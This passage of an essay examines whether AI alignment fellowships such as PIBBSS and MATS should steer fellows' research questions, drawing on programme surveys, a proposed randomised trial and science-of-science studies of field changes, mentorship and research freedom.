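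Named alumni are even more enthusiastic. An unofficial copy of the Principles of Intelligence homepage quotes Gabriel Weil, who credits the fellowship with giving him the time and support he needed to develop "my own AI governance ideas". The fellowship's project list doesn't make clear whether he chose the question behind his liability proposal himself, but this quote makes it more likely that he did. Daniel Herrmann, a philosopher from the 2022 cohort, says the relationships he made still influence how he thinks about his work.

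Some fellows find guidance and freedom compatible. MATS quotes Naci Cankaya on its own site praising "great mentorship paired with high personal autonomy". A mentor might, for example, be available when problems come up and otherwise let the fellow work independently.

Organisations choose the quotations on their homepages, so favourable ones are to be expected. Comment threads are more mixed. In a comment on Adam Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine*, a participant in the 2021–22 MATS pilot recalled it as more open-ended than the later, apprenticeship-style rounds. The openness had helped them at the time, but they were unsure whether the later change was good or bad.

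Clem von Stengel had been an affiliate and a mentor at PIBBSS before leading the 2024 fellowship. In the thread under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, von Stengel agreed with Ryan Kidd that PIBBSS should publish how it selects applicants and sets research priorities, and should ask for comments, but did not think it did this very well. An applicant whose question no mentor wanted would probably care about this openness more than a fellow would, but the surveys cover only fellows.

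### How MATS fellows rate their mentors

MATS reports average scores from fellows and mentors. In winter 2023–24, when the programme had 63 fellows, they gave their mentors an average of 8.1 out of 10. Fellows' average likelihood of recommending the programme was 9.2, and mentors' was 8.2. The previous summer, fellows had given their mentors an average of 8.0 and the programme 8.9.

Fellows liked their mentors about equally in the two cohorts, but the winter cohort seems to have given them less credit for the programme's value. In summer 2023, 61% of fellows said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. In the winter, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part. Taken literally, a fellow who gave the first answer should also give the second, but the different wording may account for some of the gap. MATS had also introduced research managers for the winter cohort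 and made fuller use of its Berkeley campus, so fellows may have found more to value besides their mentors.

MATS also reports net promoter scores, a common marketing measure that allows for people's tendency to be generous on ten-point scales. The score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower, so answers of 7 or 8 don't affect the subtraction. In the winter, the score was +74 among fellows but only +37 among mentors, even though the mentors' average rating was 8.2.

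In summer 2023, MATS mentors rated how keen they were for each fellow's research to continue, and they gave 94% of fellows at least 7 out of 10. PIBBSS's threshold of 7 for a good outcome therefore looks lenient, because a score that nearly everyone reaches can't distinguish good projects from adequate ones.

The MATS ratings also come from fellows with less academic training. Only 13% of the summer cohort and 10% of the winter cohort had a doctorate, while the typical PIBBSS fellow in 2023 was finishing one or already had one. A recent graduate with no research agenda may be happier to be given a good problem than a neuroscientist who has spent ten years developing her own questions.

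MATS has also looked beyond satisfaction, following up on 36 fellows about five months after a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. MATS reports that 75% had by then published results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers. PIBBSS could easily do the same for its mentored and mentorless fellows. An unsigned analysis on a separate website describes a broader MATS survey from late 2025, which 123 alumni answered. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond, and alumni can't really know what would have happened without the programme.

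### Problems with the evidence

Mentor surveys can't compare mentor pairing with the most independent format, because fellows in that format have no mentors to survey. A survey of the fellows themselves would also be hard to interpret, because people selected for their independence might have been equally content with a mentor.

The organisers also survey their own programmes and decide which results to publish. In a group of ten, they may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous answer, and a mentor who hopes to take part again has a reason to be polite. PIBBSS's 2023 review draws on a longer internal report, and the full version of its 2024 review is available to funders. Funding matters a great deal to a small organisation, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the fellowship. None of this suggests that anyone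 misreported a result, but a funder or a prospective fellow would learn more from all the answers than from a selection.

Nora Ammann's two accounts show how much the setting can affect what someone reports. She co-wrote the enthusiastic review of the 2023 fellowship, but expressed reservations about the first two years' research in a comment after stepping down as leader. Both accounts can be true, since research can improve a good deal and still fall short of what its organisers wanted, but the review alone gives a more favourable picture.

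Refine is a clearer example of participants being satisfied without achieving the intended research results. All five recommended the programme highly, although none met its goal. They had good reasons to be pleased, since they met many alignment researchers and, in Shimi's view, became more productive. They were judging whether the programme had been good for them, and it probably had been.

Comparing PIBBSS's cohorts with one another doesn't help much either, because so many things changed together:

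| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Research experience | Mostly graduate level | About three years more on average | Higher again |
| Place | Optional stay in Prague | Six weeks together in Prague | Three months in London |
| Project reports and symposium | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated programme director | No | No | Yes |

We can't tell whether mentors were happier in 2024 than in 2022, because PIBBSS reported answers to different questions in the two years. If they were happier, any of the changes above could be the reason. Later cohorts will differ in further ways. For example, the monthly stipend was $3,000 in 2022 and $4,000 for summer 2026, according to PIBBSS.

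### A comparison that could separate steering from selection

PIBBSS could learn much more from a randomised trial. The organisers would first admit fellows without asking whether a mentor wanted their question, and score how ready each was to work independently. Each fellow would then write down the question they most wanted to study, and a mentor with related interests would write down the question they would assign that fellow. The organisers would pair fellows with similar experience and readiness, then toss a coin to decide which of the two worked on their own question and which worked on their mentor's.

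Both fellows in a pair would still have a mentor, the same number of meetings, the same office and the same help with code, and they would write the same reports. Otherwise, the trial would compare fellows who got support with fellows who didn't. A mentor could warn a fellow that a question looked hopeless, but a fellow assigned to choose their own question would make the final decision.

Comparing fellows in the two groups who were equally ready for independence would give an estimate of the effect of steering. Comparing more and less ready fellows within one group would show how much depends on whom a programme selects. If steering helped the less ready fellows and made no difference to the more ready ones, PIBBSS would have a good reason to let only the more ready fellows choose freely. If steering helped fellows at both levels of readiness, the success of the mentorless fellows would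 look like a result of careful selection.

Someone outside PIBBSS should run the surveys and publish every answer. Reviewers from alignment and from each fellow's home field could rate the relevance and novelty of the written work without knowing who chose the research question. They should review the work again after about three years, which is how long it took for Elliott Thornley's argument about shutdown to be applied to a trained language model.

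The main obstacle is numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two groups whose ratings have a standard deviation of s, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

fellows. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a difference of one point takes 36 fellows in each group, or 72 in all. With two cohorts of 20 a year, PIBBSS would need almost two years. Close pairing could reduce this somewhat. But finding out whether steering helps less ready fellows one point more than it helps the others would take about four times as many people, which means more than seven years.

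MATS could recruit enough people much faster, although fewer of its fellows bring a question from another discipline. Some MATS fellows would probably accept random assignment. According to MATS, 24% of its winter 2023–24 fellows said that without the program they might have done alignment research with no mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one.

People who care most about their own question would be the least likely to enter such a trial, so the participants would be relatively flexible. Steering might affect them less than it would affect a scholar who came specifically to study army ants. Mentors would also know whose question each fellow was working on, and might put less effort into supervising a question they had not chosen.

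A programme that doesn't want to randomise could study a change in its own rules. Until 2025, Pivotal Research selected fellows first and then found mentors for them. Its new "mentor-first" approach, described in *Applications Open* (2025), presents the mentors to applicants from the start. Comparing fellows from before and after the switch would take little work, but the new approach probably also changes who applies and who gets in. Pivotal could have the same assessors score old and new applications on one scale, with the dates removed, and compare only fellows with similar scores. That would still miss people who didn't apply because they saw no mentor close to their subject.

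## What studies of other sciences show about steering and freedom

No alignment fellowship appears to have run a randomised trial of steering. Researchers who study science have looked at related choices across thousands of careers, often in fields old enough to show what happened decades later. None of them studied newcomers to alignment, and most counted citations or prizes, so applying their results to a three-month fellowship takes care.

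### The cost of leaving familiar work

Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature*, measured how far researchers move from their own earlier work, using millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author had cited before. If **a** and **b** record how often each journal appears in the old and new references, the size of the move, which they call a pivot, is

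pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

A pivot of 0 means a paper cites the same mix of journals as the researcher's earlier work, and 1 means the two have no journals in common. Suppose 80% of an ecologist's past references were to one ecology journal and 20% to one statistics journal. If her next paper splits its references 60% to 40% between the same two journals, the pivot is only 0.06. If she instead joins a project on language models and gives 70% of her references to a machine-learning journal, 20% to the ecology journal and 10% to the statistics journal, the pivot is 0.70.

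Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tended to have. This "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over time. The case they studied that most resembles alignment is the COVID-19 pandemic, when many scientists turned to an urgent new subject at once, and the penalty appeared there too.

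The penalty applies to changing questions and, less directly, to changing methods, since a researcher who keeps her old tools will keep citing some of the old journals. A mentor's question usually takes a fellow furthest from her past work. An ecologist who studies language models because a mentor suggested it has moved further from her field than one who asks an ecological question about AI. The penalty therefore counts somewhat in favour of home-field autonomy.

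An anonymous evaluator, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data and the method's broad applicability but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Both points matter for alignment, because readers may take longer to notice a newcomer's paper, and alignment researchers often cite forum posts, which a journal-based measure would miss. Fellows who change fields probably face a penalty too, because twelve weeks leave little time to learn a new subject, but its size may be quite different.

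According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline face a penalty at admission, before they have built up the expertise and contacts that an established scientist loses by moving. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline seems to reduce the penalty by about three quarters. If otherwise similar applicants had a 20% chance of admission in their own field and a 12% chance in a new one, such a letter would narrow the gap from eight percentage points to two. The evidence for the letter's effect is only suggestive, and applicants who can get one may differ in other ways, such as having already worked in the new field.

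An alignment mentor can write this kind of letter no matter who chose the research question. A fellow without a mentor may finish the summer with equally good work but have nobody in the field to vouch for it, unless the staff arrange for someone to read it closely.

Pivoters who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation records. If prejudice alone had made admissions committees reject pivoters, one would expect those admitted to outperform their classmates, because they had cleared a higher bar. Perhaps the committees' doubts were partly justified, or perhaps the departments gave pivoters too little help. The graduation result applies only weakly to fellowships, because a doctoral student has to qualify in the new discipline, whereas a fellow can return to their original field afterwards. The admissions result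 more closely resembles the situation of a biologist applying to a MATS stream.

### Outsiders who solve somebody else's problem

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, eventually solved the problem with a clock. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) uses the story to introduce a modern version of this arrangement, in which a firm publishes a problem and invites anyone to try to solve it.

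One study covered 166 problems that 26 firms posted on InnoCentive, a website for problem-solving contests. In most cases the firm's own scientists had already tried and failed to solve the problem. Each problem came with a deadline, a cash prize and criteria for success. Solvers did not know who else was competing, and most consulted nobody except their teammates, if they had any. The firm's scientists then judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. The firms therefore controlled the question, the form of output and the judgement of success, while solvers controlled only the method and got almost no feedback.

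The firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved. Winning entries arrived after an average of 84 days, the length of the first PIBBSS fellowship.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 people who had submitted solutions and received 320 usable responses, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each step away raised the chance of winning by 3.3% (apparently percentage points). The estimate adjusts for some people being more likely than others to enter.

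The result is weaker than its reputation suggests. The 3.3% estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and when the researchers excluded solvers who had worked in teams, the link between distance and winning was no longer significant (p = 0.11). The average rating was 2.9, so the typical solver was working inside or near the boundary of their own field. People who thought a problem was too far from what they knew presumably didn't enter. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the full relationship is an inverted U, where distance helps up to a point and then hurts, and that their data cover only the rising side.

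They also classed women as socially marginal in science. Among survey respondents, 7 of 32 women had won, compared with 32 of 288 men. But women who looked at a problem were less likely than men to submit anything, so those who did may have been unusually confident in their solutions.

How winners solved the problems is perhaps more useful to a fellowship than how far their fields were from the problems. Almost three quarters said their entry drew at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. One firm could not work out the toxicological significance of a pathology in its research, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field. Another firm wanted a way to deliver a food-grade polymer and accepted four solutions, from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist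 in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist. Each solution used a different mechanism that was familiar to the solver but new to the firm.

This supports giving fellows freedom over method when somebody in alignment can state the question precisely and recognise an answer. The MATS stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, where mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to fellows, comes close to meeting that condition, but much of alignment doesn't. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider a clear problem statement and clear success criteria essential to this kind of contest, and a mentor who asks "what is agency?" has neither.

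Failure also costs less in a contest than in a fellowship. A typical problem attracted about ten submissions, and about one submission in 22 won a prize. The average prize on offer was $29,689, and a firm that received no acceptable solution didn't have to pay it. PIBBSS spends about the same amount on each additional fellow, whether or not the project works. A programme with 20 fellows can't expect the same benefit from distant outsiders as a website with up to 80,000 potential solvers.

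Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) found a similar pattern in tens of millions of papers and patents. Papers with more surprising combinations of keywords or cited journals were more likely to be among the most cited. To measure surprise, they used a statistical model that predicted from earlier work which keywords would appear together in a paper and which journals it would cite together. The less likely a combination was under the model, the more surprising they counted the paper. A paper that paired army ants with language models, for example, would have been very surprising a few years ago.

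Shi and Evans found that these papers came most often from scientists in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant one, rather than from interdisciplinary teams or researchers with varied careers. This finding bears on the form of output as well as the choice of method, since these scientists wrote for the people who had the problem. The ecologist who saves her result for an ecology journal would be writing for her own field instead.

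Their data leave out people who tried this and never published, so they don't show what would happen to a fellow chosen at random. The association they describe may also not be causal, since a talented physicist might write both more surprising papers and better ones. The advice about audience should be safer to apply to a short fellowship than any forecast about impact, because a fellow can follow it by presenting at an alignment workshop and would lose little if it were wrong.

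### When protégés leave their mentors' topics

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) found in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* that the most successful protégés tended to move away from the agreed topic, though mentors worry that students who do so will fail. They combined doctoral records, records of who supervised whom, and publication data for 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

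Good students seek out good supervisors, so comparing famous mentors with obscure ones would mostly show who had recruited better students. Ma and colleagues therefore put mentors into groups of six, closely matched on 11 characteristics such as citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who graduated before the prize could not have chosen that mentor because of it, and they and the other mentors' students took first jobs at universities of similar rank.

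Protégés of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves. They were still 2.1 times as likely after the researchers controlled for other differences, including the protégés' own citations and co-authors. Something about these mentors seems to have helped, unless the matching missed a difference between the protégés.

In the same analysis, protégés did better the more their topics differed from their mentor's, and worse the larger the share of their papers they had written with the mentor. Ma and colleagues write that going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which would cut the odds to about 22% of their original value (e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.22). The coefficient in their table is larger, about −2.8, and would cut the odds to 6% of their original value.

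Differences in career length may explain part of this. Two students might each write five papers with their supervisor. If one publishes five more and leaves research, half of her papers are joint. If the other publishes 95 more over a long career, only 5% of hers are. The second student is far more likely to win a prize, though both began in the same way. The analysis controls for a protégé's citations and number of co-authors, but its listed controls don't include the number of papers the protégé wrote. A long career also gives someone more time to move on to new topics.

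The study covers the choice of questions over a whole career and can't show who chose the first one. It would count a student as independent if they spent four years on their supervisor's problem and then chose their own. The results are therefore compatible with heavy steering at the start, provided that it ends. A three-month fellowship covers only the start, so the results don't justify leaving a newcomer without guidance. They do give a mentor reason to hope that the fellow will be working on something else in five years.

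Ma and colleagues also found that the benefit took a long time to show. For about ten years after graduation, protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than their counterparts, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. The order then reversed, so anyone who compared the two groups after five years would have recommended the wrong mentors.

They suggest that the better mentors passed on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside someone, such as how to select a problem, frame a question or respond to a reviewer. A protégé can apply these skills to an entirely different topic. If so, a fellow who keeps her own questions may still benefit from a mentor's help in judging them. Teaching these skills takes time and attention, however, and protégés did worse when their mentor had more students. It's also unclear how much tacit knowledge alignment mentors have, since the field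 is young and its researchers still disagree about which results matter.

Ma and colleagues also cite a study that asked 62 highly productive academics to name their most successful protégés. Most chose people whose careers were "essentially identical to their own". This is relevant to the PIBBSS surveys, in which mentors rated how projects had turned out, because a mentor who judges success by resemblance will give low marks to a fellow who has usefully taken a different direction.

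Schmidt Science Fellows, which funds people with new doctorates to work in a different discipline, separates two jobs that an alignment mentor usually combines. A scientific supervisor directs the research in the host laboratory, and a personal mentor advises the fellow on everything else. The personal mentor has no project to staff, so the fellow can ask whether to abandon the supervisor's topic and expect a fairly disinterested answer. Research managers could fill a similar role in an alignment fellowship, and they are easier to find than specialists.

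### Freedom with time to fail

Biologists in the United States can get funding on very different terms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, mostly funds defined projects with short review cycles, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people rather than projects. It gives its investigators great freedom to experiment, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success.

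Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared Howard Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. They gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records made them plausible Howard Hughes appointees, and compared how much each group's publication records changed. For example, if an investigator went from two highly cited papers a year to four after the appointment, and a comparable NIH scientist went from two to three over the same period, the estimated effect would be one paper a year. Comparing only the investigator's output before and after the appointment would have given an estimate of two.

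The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and their research moved into new areas. They also had more flops, papers cited less than even their least-cited work from before the appointment, as one would expect of people who took bigger risks. The flops are also evidence against the idea that the institute's prestige alone explains the results, because prestige should have attracted readers to the weak papers too. Prestige and generous funding may still explain some of the gain in highly cited papers. The method also can't remove every difference between the groups, since the institute may have spotted promise that a publication record doesn't show.

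Two of the five decisions changed together here. Investigators chose their questions, and the institute postponed judging whether they had succeeded. Azoulay told MIT News that people who want researchers to branch out must give them time to experiment, and that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

A three-month fellowship can let fellows choose their question, but it can't give them much time before they must show results. PIBBSS's mentorless fellows picked their own topics but still had to present something at a symposium in September, which made their position closer to that of the NIH scientists than the Howard Hughes ones. AFFINE's organisers found that promising not to judge fellows on output may not be enough to remove this pressure. The Howard Hughes result is therefore weak evidence on whether an unsteered summer fellowship is better than a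 steered one. It is better evidence about longer programmes such as the MATS Residency, though the panel that reviews residents at the end of each block could bring back the pressure that the Howard Hughes institute removes.

The investigators were also accomplished scientists working within a discipline they knew. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Its fellows set their own agendas, but they already have doctorates and stay for years. A senior physicist who is new to alignment has similar research experience but less knowledge of the subject.

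### Where the studies pull apart

These results appear to conflict. Hill and colleagues found that researchers lose impact when they move, while three of the other teams found some advantage in distance or independence. Some of the conflict arises because the teams measured distance from different things.

| Study | What is far from what | Result of greater distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | New work from the author's own earlier work | Lower impact |
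| *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* | The new discipline from the student's old one | Harder to enter, fewer graduate |
| Jeppesen and Lakhani | The problem from the solver's expertise | Slightly better chance of winning |
| Shi and Evans | The author's field from the readers' field | More surprising papers |
| Ma and colleagues | The protégé's topics from the mentor's | More prizes |

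The crystallographer worked on a problem far from her expertise, but with tools she used every day. If she had written a paper about it, many of her references would have come from crystallography, so Hill's method might have recorded a modest pivot. An ecologist who learns machine learning from scratch to join an interpretability project also enters a new field, but she changes her tools as well as her problem and gives up most of what she knew how to do.

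All these results fit fairly well with an arrangement in which someone in alignment supplies the problem and the fellow works on it with methods from her home field. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers did something like this when they used computational mechanics to study what a neural network represents, although they chose the problem themselves. The arrangement would rule out some projects that a fellowship might want, including any in which the outsider contributes by noticing a problem that nobody in alignment has stated. None of the five teams examined that case directly, and it could not arise in the contests because the firms wrote the problems.

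Unfamiliar work can do worse on average and still produce more of the rare big successes. Suppose 85 of 100 risky papers get 2 citations each and 15 get 100, for an average of 16.7, while 90 of 100 safe papers get 10 citations each and 10 get 100, for an average of 19. A funder who cared only about breakthroughs should prefer the risky papers. The extra flops among Howard Hughes investigators fit this pattern, but the results for people who changed fields do not. Hill and colleagues found that highly cited papers also became rarer as pivots grew, and the doctoral students who changed discipline had no greater chance of exceptional success to make up for their lower graduation rate. Risk seems to help when people take it in a field they know, but these studies have not shown a similar benefit from changing fields.

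The evidence on mentors is also mixed. A contact in the new discipline helped applicants get in, and good mentors seem to have helped their students for decades. The contest winners had no mentor, but somebody else had spent months or years making their problem precise, which is much of what a mentor does for a newcomer. A programme that removes the mentor therefore has to find someone else to do that work or choose fellows who can do it alone.

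### Citations and relevance to safety

Most of these studies measure success at least partly by citations. Later authors may cite a paper because it was useful or because it was wrong in a way worth discussing, so a citation doesn't show that the paper made an AI system safer. A method that makes language models cheaper to train could be cited thousands of times without helping anyone align them, and could make matters worse if it speeds up development more than safety research. Citation counts might also miss useful safety work, such as a short note that persuades a company to drop a dangerous training method.

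Researchers can adjust citation counts for the size of a field by comparing papers only with others from the same field and year. This stops a mediocre machine-learning paper from scoring higher than an excellent ecology paper just because more people write about machine learning. The adjusted counts still don't show whether a paper is relevant to safety, because they depend on what other researchers choose to cite, and those researchers may have no interest in safety.

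Citation counts could wrongly favour either model. A fellow who follows a mentor into a popular area of interpretability may be cited by the many people working there, whether or not the area produces useful results. A fellow who stays in ecology can earn citations from ecologists for a paper that alignment researchers never read. Prizes and elections to academies have the same weakness and take longer, and alignment has few prizes to count.

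Of the five studies, only Jeppesen and Lakhani's used a test set by the organisation that had the problem. A firm said in advance what it needed, and its scientists checked whether the entry provided it. Alignment programmes could use this kind of test even where they can't run a contest. Before a project starts, the organisers could ask someone who trains or evaluates AI systems what result would change their work, then ask the same person a year later whether it had. For a theoretical project, the answer after a year will often be "not yet", as it would have been at least twice for Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown.
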